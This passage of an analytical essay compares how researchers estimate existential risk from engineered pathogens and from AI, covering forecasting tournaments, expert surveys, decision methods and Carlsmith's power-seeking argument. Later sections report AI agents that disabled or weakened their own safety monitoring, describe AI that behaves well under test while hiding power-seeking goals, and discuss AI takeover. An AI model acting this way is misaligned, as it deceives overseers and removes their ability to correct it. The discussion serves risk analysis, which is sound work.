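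| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees, which map the combinations of failures that lead to disaster | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks, which also show how one failure affects the chance of another | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's judgement | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
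| Surveys that combine many opinions | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Giving some forecasters more weight | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation, with training or discussion | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

Millett and Snyder-Beattie's power laws and the laboratory-accident chains both count as simple models, which received low grades on everything except accessibility. Beard and colleagues cite Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate and Fouchier's as an example of how widely two such models can differ.

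A Bayesian network could correct one of the faults in Fouchier's calculation by representing how quarantine and antiviral treatment both depend on somebody noticing an exposure. But the analyst has to supply a probability for every such connection, and when evidence is scarce, those choices can largely determine the answer. The analyst would still have to guess how often a pandemic would end in extinction.

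Beard and colleagues found no method that was best for every purpose. They recommended wider use of structured elicitation, especially the Delphi technique, in which experts revise their answers over several rounds after seeing an anonymous summary of one another's reasons. They also criticised researchers for repeating weak estimates when better ones were available, and for omitting their reasoning or uncertainty to protect their reputations.

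The grades are informal judgements about procedure, and nobody can check them against how accurately the methods predict existential catastrophes. The utility grade depends partly on whether people find a method credible, which is useful to know when communicating a result but isn't evidence that it is right.

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute replied in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. He separated the probability of an initial disaster, P1, from the probability that it would be severe enough to count as an existential catastrophe, P2. The overall probability is

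P1 × P2

On engineered pathogens, the experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament disagreed mostly about P2. A method that is good for estimating one factor may be nearly useless for estimating the other, as laboratory records are for P2.

Baum also argued that the easiest methods to use generally produce the poorest results, and that decision-makers only sometimes need a probability. Beard, Rowe and Fox replied in *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020). They accepted that rigour trades off against accessibility, but said the field could easily improve on both. This seems right for the faults they had identified, because publishing one's reasoning and a range of uncertainty takes little work compared with building a large model.

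### Reasons nobody can check

Publishing the reasoning in research on biological risk may be dangerous, because a detailed explanation of why an organism could kill everyone might help someone who wanted to make it. This is an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information.

For this reason, the Forecasting Research Institute kept extinction by pathogens out of the 2022 tournament's debates. As a result, there is no written record of why the experts' median estimate for an engineered pathogen was 100 times the superforecasters'. One group may have known something important that the other didn't, or made a mistake that a short conversation would have corrected.

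There is a good case for this caution. Nobody can reliably withdraw information once it has spread, and whoever publishes it can't know what readers will be able to add. A few people can check an argument without making it available to everyone. Publication may also have little benefit. If a better estimate of extinction risk wouldn't change any policy, even a slight chance of helping an attacker could outweigh the benefit of publishing it.

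The case against secrecy is that outsiders can't check reasoning they haven't seen. Ord and colleagues consider independent replication the most effective way to remove many kinds of mistake. Without it, people have to judge an estimate by the reputation of whoever made it. Beard and colleagues observe that the media and policymakers often welcome a famous academic's estimate, even though one person's judgement is one of the worst methods for dealing with uncertainty.

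Secrecy can also bias the published record in either direction, and a reader who sees only that record can't tell which. If researchers publish reassuring arguments and withhold alarming ones, the risk will look smaller than it would on the full evidence. If they publish alarming conclusions but withhold the arguments for them, weak arguments may escape criticism and the risk may look larger.

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) warns that the moral and empirical assumptions behind much research on existential risk may be particularly vulnerable to misuse and to securitisation, the treatment of an issue as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures. The paper calls for a more diverse field and more democratic policy recommendations. Both are harder to achieve if only a small, trusted group can see the evidence.

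Experts may also keep quiet for reasons unrelated to information hazards. Beard and colleagues describe an unpublished study in which David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a *natural* disease that kills a billion people. Many disputed that this could happen. Manheim pointed out that other natural events can be catastrophic, asked for a fundamental reason why disease should be different, and had the specialists think through possible scenarios. Eventually only one still called it impossible, because they believed public health measures would always be sufficient. Even then, the specialists refused to be quoted because they thought discussing such extreme events could damage their reputations.

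Manheim's questions drew out useful reasons that a simple survey would have missed. They may also have encouraged the specialists to agree with him, and without a full published record it is hard to judge how much of the change came from better reasoning.

Private review could provide some of the checking that secrecy prevents. Ord and colleagues suggest dividing assessors into a team that tries to estimate the risk objectively and a "red" team that tries to demonstrate it. The teams would criticize each other's work over repeated rounds. They could work without publishing dangerous details, but outsiders would still have to trust whoever chose the members.

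The tournament's organisers were right to worry about publishing biological detail, but much of the disagreement about P2 concerns food supplies, remote communities and whether survivors could rebuild, which are much safer subjects to publish on. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins discuss them openly. Forecasters could have explained their views on these subjects without describing any organism, which would have made the hundredfold disagreement easier to understand.

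### When gathering evidence adds to the risk

Research on an organism that doesn't yet exist can increase the danger, because scientists may be unable to learn how it would behave without developing methods that make it easier to create. If they stop, they avoid that added danger but remain uncertain whether the organism would be harmful.

The National Academies committee on synthetic cells recommended more research on how such cells persist, interact with other species and respond to built-in limits on their growth. It also listed questions for project reviewers, including whether the work would lower the technical barriers to making harmful biological systems. A proposed study could therefore provide the evidence the committee wants but also raise one of the concerns it told reviewers to check for.

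Whether research reduces the risk depends on what people do with the results. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone will make a particular organism if researchers leave it alone. Research would reveal whether the organism is dangerous but would also make it easier to build. Building it does no damage if it is harmless, so the research reduces the risk only if finding that the organism is dangerous lowers the chance that someone builds it below 10%. That chance could fall close to zero if everyone heeds the warning, but it could rise above 10% if a few people ignore the warning or see the danger as a reason to build the organism.

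This calculation leaves out any defences the research makes possible, which would count in favour of doing the research. It also assumes that the research gives a clear answer. An ambiguous result could make the organism easier to build without persuading anyone not to build it.

The dilemma is less severe when scientists can safely study part of the question, such as immune responses to isolated mirror molecules. But these tests can't show how the whole organism would behave in nature, so people have to decide whether to proceed before the most informative evidence is available.

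### Deciding without agreed probabilities

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on public risk assessment, argues that rough and contested probabilities are unavoidable when doing nothing is also a choice. A government that waits for a reliable estimate of the risk from an engineered organism is in effect choosing to keep its current policy.

RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also counts disagreement about how to value the possible outcomes as a form of deep uncertainty. Two people who accept the same probability of extinction may still disagree about how much weight to give future generations.

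The National Academies committee distinguished uncertainty, where people know what they don't know, from ignorance, where they are unaware of what they don't know. It found that either can make ordinary quantitative analysis unreliable for synthetic cells, and recommended supplementing that analysis with methods such as robust decision making, multicriteria decision analysis and precautionary reasoning.

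Helgeson (2018) argues in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* that applied methods for such decisions pay more attention than standard decision theory to how people set up a decision. This matters because a calculation covers only the policies and harms that people include in it.

### Robust decision making

Robust decision making looks for a policy that works acceptably in many possible futures, instead of the best policy for the future that seems most likely. It usually proceeds as follows:

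1. The participants state their goals, the policies they could adopt and the facts they can't settle.
2. Analysts use a computer model to see how each policy performs in a large number of possible futures, without first deciding how likely each one is.
3. They identify the conditions in which each policy fails badly.
4. The participants compare the policies under those conditions, improve them and test them again.

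One way to compare policies is by regret. In any given future, a policy's regret is its loss minus the loss under the policy that would have been best in that future. The following losses are invented for illustration.

| Policy on mirror bacteria | Loss if they would be harmless | Loss if they would be dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Allow all research | 0 | 1,000 |
| Stop research at a checkpoint | 2 | 100 |
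| Prohibit most research | 10 | 20 |

If mirror bacteria would be dangerous, prohibition is the best policy, with a loss of 20. Allowing all research then has a regret of 980, meaning that its loss is 980 higher than the best policy's, and the checkpoint has a regret of 80. If the bacteria would be harmless, prohibition has a regret of 10 because it prevents useful research. Prohibition therefore has the smallest maximum regret.

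In the same table, allowing all research minimises the expected loss when the chance that mirror bacteria would be dangerous is below about 0.2%. The checkpoint does so between 0.2% and 9%, and prohibiting most research does so above that. Someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 5% can therefore support the same policy, which illustrates Baum's point that a precise probability is not always needed.

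However, a person who estimated the probability at 1% and followed the regret rule would choose prohibition, even though the checkpoint has a lower expected loss. The rule doesn't require a stated probability, but it leads to the choice that someone more worried about the danger would make. Counting the futures in which a policy succeeds has a similar problem. It gives every future equal weight, so analysts can change the result by adding more futures of one kind.

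Robust decision making also needs a model that can calculate outcomes. Flood planners can vary rainfall and population in a model they have checked against past floods. Nobody has comparable observations of a mirror bacterium spreading through ecosystems. Thousands of simulations would show what follows from the modellers' assumptions, but couldn't reveal a danger that all the modellers had left out.

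### Multicriteria decision analysis

Multicriteria decision analysis is useful when people disagree about values as well as facts. The participants choose the policies to compare and the criteria that matter to them, such as safety, medical benefits and cost. They score each policy on each criterion, decide how much weight each criterion deserves, and add up the results:

total = (weight 1 × score 1) + (weight 2 × score 2) + …

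They then change the scores and weights to see whether the ranking changes.

Suppose staged research on an organism scores 4 out of 10 for safety and 8 for benefits, while prohibition scores 9 for safety and 3 for benefits. With equal weights, both policies score 6. Prohibition scores higher if safety gets more than half the weight, and staged research does if safety gets less. Participants can then see that they disagree about how much safety matters, which a dispute about biology might otherwise have hidden.

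This openness also shows how much depends on who chooses the weights. Scientists who make mirror molecules may value the benefits differently from farmers whose crops could be at risk, and future generations can't take part. Involving a wider group, in line with Cremer and Kemp's call for more democratic recommendations, would make the weights more representative but wouldn't make the safety scores more accurate.

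Those scores are especially doubtful for existential risks. Giving a policy 4 out of 10 for safety means combining the likelihood of a catastrophe with its severity, so the score still depends on the disputed probability but makes it harder to see. Adding the scores also lets enough small advantages outweigh a greater chance of extinction. People who find that unacceptable can require every policy to reach a minimum safety score, but they then need a way to decide what the minimum should be and whether a policy meets it.

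### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the idea that people should sometimes act against a serious danger before they have proof of it. *Precaution Studies* (2016), a student synthetic biology project by the SDU-Denmark iGEM team, describes a three-part version that the philosopher Daniel Steel developed.

The first part prohibits decision rules that use scientific uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. The second, which Steel calls the tripod, requires people to specify how serious a possible harm must be, how much evidence for it they require and what precaution they will take if both conditions hold. Under the third, proportionality, a precaution should not fail the same test that the original activity failed, and if several precautions would work, people should prefer the less costly one.

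The recommendation against making mirror bacteria fits this structure if a plausible mechanism counts as enough evidence. The precaution looks proportionate because work on mirror molecules could continue, and no one has shown that not making the bacteria would cause a comparable catastrophe.

The answer is less clear for research on dangerous influenza viruses. If the work could help prevent a natural pandemic, stopping it might also lead to many deaths. Someone applying the principle would have to compare the danger of a laboratory accident with the danger of losing that protection, and estimates of both are disputed. The principle works best when the precaution itself carries little risk.

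Critics such as Zhu say the principle could justify banning almost anything. A related objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities matter, anyone can demand action by describing a large enough disaster. Requiring a plausible mechanism excludes some of these claims, such as the one about dropping a pencil. But it doesn't settle how plausible the mechanism must be, so supporters and critics can accept the same version of the principle and still disagree about a particular organism.

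This disagreement has already affected policy. A commission that advised President Obama on synthetic biology recommended "prudent vigilance" and no new federal regulations. According to BioEdge's *Synthetic biology report under fire*, 58 environmental, public-interest and religious groups objected that the commission had ignored the precautionary principle. They wanted strong federal oversight and thought the commission relied too much on safeguards such as "suicide genes", which are meant to make an escaped organism destroy itself. Vigilance is reasonable if people can detect a problem and still correct it, but if an organism could spread too far to be recalled, its safeguards would have to work the first time.

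## Comparison with estimates of AI catastrophic risk

Researchers who estimate the risk from AI have even less history to draw on than those who study engineered pathogens. No AI disaster has killed people on a mass scale, so analysts can't fit curves to past events as they do for epidemics and wars. Humanity's long survival doesn't limit the risk either, because AI, like engineered organisms, is new. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for calculating P(doom), a person's own probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Analysts therefore rely on judgement and on estimating the probability of each step that could lead to catastrophe. They can also test existing AI systems, which isn't possible with mirror bacteria because none have been made.

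According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Comparing an AI estimate that includes loss of control with a pathogen forecast that counts only deaths would exaggerate the difference between the two dangers.

### The tournament's forecasts for AI

The 2022 forecasting tournament allows a fairer comparison because its organisers used the same death tolls for AI and engineered pathogens. The medians for AI, shown here beside those for pathogens, come from Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute.

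| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 0.38% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% within five years | 0.8% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogen leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 0.01% | 1% |

About 30 AI specialists answered the AI questions, compared with seven biorisk specialists for the pathogen questions.

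Experts and superforecasters disagreed more about AI than about any other danger when the gap is measured in percentage points, as the Forecasting Research Institute stressed when it announced the results. But the ratio between their estimates was far larger for engineered pathogens, where the experts' median probability of extinction was about 100 times the superforecasters', compared with about 8 times for AI.

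For AI, the superforecasters and experts disagreed mainly about whether a catastrophe would happen. They nearly agreed on how likely one would be to end in extinction, since dividing the median for extinction by the median for the smaller catastrophe gives a chance of about 1 in 6 for the superforecasters and 1 in 4 for the experts. For pathogens, most of the disagreement was about how likely a catastrophe would be to end in extinction.

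The superforecasters' estimates imply that an AI catastrophe is about 14 times as likely to end in extinction as one caused by an engineered pathogen. As with pathogens, they thought a nuclear catastrophe was much less likely to end in extinction than an AI catastrophe, giving a 4% chance of nuclear catastrophe and a 0.074% chance of nuclear extinction. A plausible reason is that survivors of a war or a pandemic can regroup, whereas an AI system that had killed a tenth of humanity might still be working against the rest.

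Unlike the extinction questions about pathogens, the AI questions went through all four stages of the tournament, so there is a written record of the arguments. Some sceptics pointed out that millions of people live in remote places, an argument also made about pandemics, and added that an AI system would have little reason to go to the great effort of killing them. Others argued that people would give AI control of critical systems because it was so efficient, and that a hostile system might need to succeed only once. The debate made the disagreement easier to understand but changed few participants' minds, so open discussion probably would not have closed the gap on pathogens either.

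Median estimates of the risk of extinction from AI were lower among the participants who best predicted other people's answers, at 0.088% for 16 superforecasters and 0.24% for five experts. Hadshar warns that superforecasters did well on this measure because they were good at predicting one another. They are a small group who have often discussed forecasts together, which may explain their success better than general accuracy does.

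The AI figures are also old. Participants stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Someone who held both of the superforecasters' figures could consistently give AGI by 2070 a chance of at most 22.5%, and for the experts' figures the limit is a third. By the participants' reasoning, anyone who now thinks AGI by 2070 is likely would start from an estimate much closer to 1% or 6%.

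Earlier estimates were also higher for AI than for engineered pathogens. The 2008 Oxford survey had a median of 5% for extinction by AI and 2% for extinction by the biggest engineered pandemic. Ord's figures are 1 in 10 for AI and 1 in 30 for engineered pathogens. The tournament's experts likewise gave AI three times the probability they gave pathogens, but the superforecasters gave it 38 times the probability. The superforecasters therefore differed from the others more on extinction by disease, which they considered far less likely, than on AI.

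### Surveys of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues. Each respondent randomly received one of three questions about the extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

| Question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
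| Will future AI advances cause it? | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Will human inability to control advanced AI cause it? | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Will future AI advances cause it within 100 years? | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is one way in which AI could cause the outcome, so the outcome can't be more probable through loss of control than through AI in general. Yet the median estimate for loss of control was twice as high, and the 2022 round of the survey had the same pattern. Each person saw only one version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves. But naming a mechanism seems to have made people think the outcome more likely, much as Sandberg and Bostrom suspected that listing dangers had done in 2008. If wording can double the median among AI researchers, the difference between 5% and 10% means little.

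Only 15% of those contacted took part. Grace and colleagues also point out that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. Some of the forecasts already look much too slow. In aggregate, respondents expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems publishable in the top mathematics journals, but three years later, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a collection of manuscripts on AI-generated mathematics (cited in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, 2026). This is a good reason to distrust the survey's dates, but weaker evidence that its extinction estimates are too low, because someone can misjudge when AI will become capable and still be right about what happens afterwards.

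The team ran the survey again in 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, but researchers still use the 2023 answers as a benchmark. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the first of the three questions. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, a much narrower range than among the human researchers. The models' agreement adds very little evidence, because developers train them on overlapping text that includes published estimates of this risk, and the models are probably reproducing what people have written. Human experts who read the same books and attend the same meetings have the same problem to a lesser degree.

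*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many skilled AI researchers had little exposure to the central concepts of AI safety, and that those least familiar with them were the least concerned. This could be because learning the arguments persuades people, or because people who already worry are more likely to learn them. The same difficulty arose in Manheim's interviews with infectious disease specialists.

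### Expert panels in 2025 and 2026

Newer panels have asked narrower questions. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi technique, which Beard and colleagues had recommended for existential risk. Assuming no additional precautions, the panel put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 10% or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. The mean estimate for AI systems with dangerous capabilities was 21.5%. Assuming practical precautions, the estimates stayed above 10% for five of the 24.

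These figures are much higher than the tournament's mainly because the threshold is much lower. An event counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible harm. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000, whereas the tournament required the deaths of one in ten, and a disaster could qualify on financial losses alone. The 24 categories also overlap, so their estimates can't be added to give a total risk. Saeri and colleagues say that the numbers summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. They are less careful when they cite the tournament as giving roughly a 3% chance of extinction from AI, which was only the experts' median. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

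Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) uses the same threshold as the tournament. In May and June 2026, AI experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

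| Catastrophe by | Median if progress is slow | Median if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

By the end of 2030, readers should be able to see which scenario is closer to the truth and choose between estimates that differ by a factor of five. Forecasters of biological risk have used the same technique for smaller epidemics, but nobody has published a matching pair of forecasts for extinction by an engineered organism.

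The panel also estimated the probability of a smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters, who were usually less worried than the experts. People will be able to check these forecasts even if no catastrophe occurs.

In September 2026, several AI researchers gave their own estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* records that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These estimates are not directly comparable because they differ in the period they cover and the conditions they assume. Axios reports that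 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who has given 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who offers such a probability is "just making a wild guess". Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics is also a personal judgement.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, is the closest AI counterpart to the laboratory-accident chains. Carlsmith considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from having power over people. He gives a probability for each of six premises about the period up to 2070, assuming that the earlier ones are true.

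| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
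| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and would have added a percentage point or two for routes that don't fit the premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Faster progress in AI can hardly explain the whole revision, because the product would be only 9.9% even if the first two premises were certain and the others unchanged. He must also have become more worried about a later premise or about other routes.

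He acknowledges that his estimates are unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. His range is wider than the range from Millett and Snyder-Beattie's accident chain partly because he varied every step.

The two chains differ most in the probability that a disaster becomes an existential catastrophe. Millett and Snyder-Beattie put this at 1 in 10,000 for a pandemic. Carlsmith gave a 40% chance that AI that had caused a trillion dollars of damage would go on to disempower humanity. The amount of damage can't justify the 40%, since he cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States alone about $16 trillion. His reason must be that the damage would come from systems still seeking power, in a world where people had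 already failed to make such systems safe or to respond properly to earlier warnings.

### Objections to the premises

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues against the third and fourth premises. Carlsmith and others support them with the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so AI systems with many different goals would seek it. Thorstad replies that finding something useful doesn't mean being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument works only if AI systems want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

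He accepts that AI systems can learn the wrong goals. In one experiment, a program trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. But he thinks such examples come from simple programs, and that language models understand instructions and morality too well to make similar mistakes on a catastrophic scale. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer told only to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he suggested harming everyone alive to speed up the research, the model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

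The refusal is decent evidence against the old fear that AI would follow instructions so literally that it caused disaster. It is much weaker evidence about how an agent would carry out a long task, because an AI that can say what is right may not do it. Thorstad's main criticism doesn't depend on this example. He argues, as he did against Ord and against Millett and Snyder-Beattie, that a strong conclusion needs a correspondingly strong argument. He gives no probability of his own. If a reader halved the probability of each premise in response to his criticism, Carlsmith's 5.1% would fall to 1.3%.

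Other critics think multiplying makes the answer too low. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, refers to the "multi-stage fallacy". People hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so each additional premise pushes the product down. Someone who never gives a premise more than 90% can't get more than about 53% from six premises, however strong the evidence. When estimating later premises, people may also fail to imagine properly that the earlier ones have come true, and so give probabilities that suit the world as it is now.

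Carlsmith lists these biases himself, and adds that the conclusion could be true even if some of the premises were false. He replies that a shorter argument can hide steps that must all happen. He also rewrote the argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He had tried to make the two versions consistent, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

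Soares gave the same three premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, and thought even that was probably too low. Both analysts used the same three premises, so the number of premises can't explain the 17-fold difference between their estimates. The first premise accounts for a factor of 1.3, the second for 2.7, and the third, which covers the step to existential catastrophe, for nearly 5. As with engineered pathogens, the analysts disagree most about the step for which they have the least evidence.

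### Tests, trends and incidents

AI researchers can at least test existing systems repeatedly under controlled conditions and compare the results across generations. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported the latest trend on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and METR finds that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

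Existing AI models provide better evidence about future ones than biologists have about organisms that nobody has made. An AI model's successors will probably share much of its design and training. Biologists can study isolated mirror proteins, but these are parts of a possible organism, not an early and weaker version of it. In 2021, Carlsmith's first premise was a guess about the next half-century, but researchers can now watch progress towards it.

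Reported incidents also provide some evidence about AI risk. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* reports that by 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* covers two cases that OpenAI described later that month, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. These cases show that some kinds of unwanted behaviour occur outside thought experiments. They can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody outside the company knows how many tasks the agents performed or how many failures went unnoticed. Reports of laboratory accidents also leave out how much work was done and how many accidents went unnoticed.

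Even a complete record of incidents would contain only events that humanity survived easily. An analyst who used it to estimate the chance of extinction would have to extrapolate to far worse events, the same problem Millett and Snyder-Beattie faced with terrorist attacks.

Tests have another limitation that is peculiar to AI. Carlsmith argues that a system with harmful long-term goals might behave well long after its release, until seeking power openly was worth the risk of getting caught. A model that behaves well in a test could therefore still have such goals. A bacterium may behave differently outside the laboratory, but it has no plan to mislead the people who study it. Axios cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which concluded that today's systems weren't capable of causing humanity to lose control.

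### From a test score to expected harm

A time horizon of 27 hours is an amount of human work, not a probability that anything will go wrong. GovAI, a research institute that studies AI governance, has published a report on converting capability tests into estimates of harm. For misuse by people, any such conversion is another chain of steps. In its simplest form, the extra harm per year from giving people access to a model is

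attempts × (chance of success with AI − chance of success without it) × harm per success

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people attempt some crime 50 times a year, AI raises their chance of success from 1% to 3%, and each success kills 200 people. AI then adds 50 × 0.02 × 200 = 200 expected deaths a year.

A capability test can help estimate only the part in brackets, and the laboratory trial that Parry and colleagues describe suggests that it may mislead even there. The number of attempts depends on how many people want to cause harm and whether the new tool leads more of them to try. The harm per success depends partly on how well everyone else responds. Safeguards in the model can reduce the first two terms, but a test of the unprotected model would not measure that effect.

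It is easy to forget to subtract the risk that would exist without AI. A model that performs a task perfectly adds little risk if people could already do the task without it, while a mediocre model may add a great deal if it helps with the one part they couldn't do. Models with the same test score can therefore add very different amounts of risk, depending on what the test covers.

The formula doesn't apply to an AI system that acts against everyone's wishes, because the analyst would also need to know how often the system would try to cause harm, which a test of ability can't measure. To estimate existential risk, both versions also need the probability that a very harmful event ends humanity or permanently ruins its future. Neither capability tests nor records of laboratory infections can provide that probability.

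### RAND's attempt to refute its own hypothesis

A RAND team led by Michael Vermeer assessed the risk of extinction from AI without using probabilities, as he describes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. It then tried to disprove this hypothesis by examining nuclear war, disease and climate change, which people often regard as existential dangers. It considered whether AI could kill everyone but not whether it would try.

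The team concluded that it would be very hard, but not impossible, for AI to cause extinction, and that none of the scenarios it examined could happen by accident. An AI would need to aim to cause extinction, control important physical systems, get help from people for long enough, and keep operating after society had collapsed. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build a system that meets all four conditions, perhaps without intending to.

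RAND's approach has an advantage over a survey, because readers can check each reason for mistakes. But failing to find a convincing scenario doesn't prove the hypothesis, although finding one would refute it. Critics objected that RAND had considered three familiar dangers and that a system more intelligent than its analysts might find another. This objection is fair, but it would apply to any list of dangers.

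Their more damaging objection is that an AI system wouldn't have to kill everyone to take control, just as armies have conquered countries after killing a tiny share of the population. Once in control, it could cause extinction later or leave people alive but permanently powerless. RAND's reasons for expecting survivors don't address such a takeover, which is the main subject of Carlsmith's argument. Those reasons are more relevant to a pathogen, because it can't take control of the survivors.

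Vermeer rejects the idea of halting AI development as a precaution, because people care a great deal about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He recommends AI safety research and measures that would help people survive any disaster, such as fewer nuclear weapons and better pandemic surveillance. RAND's later strategy against mirror life also doesn't estimate a probability, but the expected benefits of mirror life are small. When an activity has large benefits, the decision depends much more on how likely the catastrophe is, and the hypothesis test was not designed to estimate that likelihood.

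### Differences between AI and organisms

Carlsmith distinguishes AI that seeks power from technology that merely fails. A crashed plane or a melted reactor does damage that "remains passive", and radioactive contamination doesn't try to avoid cleanup. An engineered organism falls between the two. Its descendants can evolve to survive countermeasures, but it can't anticipate those measures or negotiate with the people who carry them out. A public health agency that finds an effective response to a pathogen can therefore expect it to work for a while, whereas a capable AI agent might change its behaviour as soon as it learned of efforts to stop it.

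Deploying AI is in some ways easier to reverse than releasing a self-replicating organism. Carlsmith expects that many early failures would be containable, and that companies and governments would respond by recalling products or changing laws. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 12 June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after their release. Nobody could recall a bacterium that had established itself in the soil. But the difference depends on how a company distributes its model. Axios points out that some powerful models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. A government can't reliably withdraw downloaded copies, which makes releasing such a model more like releasing an organism.

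An outbreak can grow from a few cases to a global emergency within weeks, but the science behind mirror bacteria may take decades. AI technology changes within months. Carlsmith argues that rapid progress gives people less time to learn from small failures, and both the optimists and the pessimists on the 2026 panel agreed. Evidence also goes out of date quickly. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues could use fossils to study natural extinction risk because natural hazards had changed so little, but by the time a careful trial of an AI model is published, people may have stopped using that model.

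The companies that build AI hold much of the best evidence about it. They can test models before anyone else has access, as Anthropic could when it voluntarily withheld its Mythos model, and they decide which incidents to publish. Saeri and colleagues' panel assigned developers, governments and regulators the most responsibility for AI risks, but judged users and the general public the most vulnerable to them. In biology, universities, companies and government laboratories each hold part of the evidence, and information hazards limit what they publish. Outsiders in both fields have to trust people who may have reasons to withhold information, but AI companies also have a commercial interest in how risky AI is judged to be.

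### What the fields have borrowed

*The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from theoretical ecology's models of populations and ecosystems. It treats AI systems partly as a spreading population instead of examining one system at a time, which could be useful if many interacting agents create dangers that no single agent would. Ecologists can compare their models with counts of real animals, but AI researchers will need comparable data to test whether the indicators predict anything before they can put much weight on the results.

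AI researchers have also looked to biology for examples of restraint. MIRI published Grace's history of the Asilomar conference for this reason, and Carlsmith cites human cloning and some kinds of genetic engineering as technologies that people have largely chosen not to pursue. These examples show that restraint is possible, but human cloning was never as profitable as AI already is.

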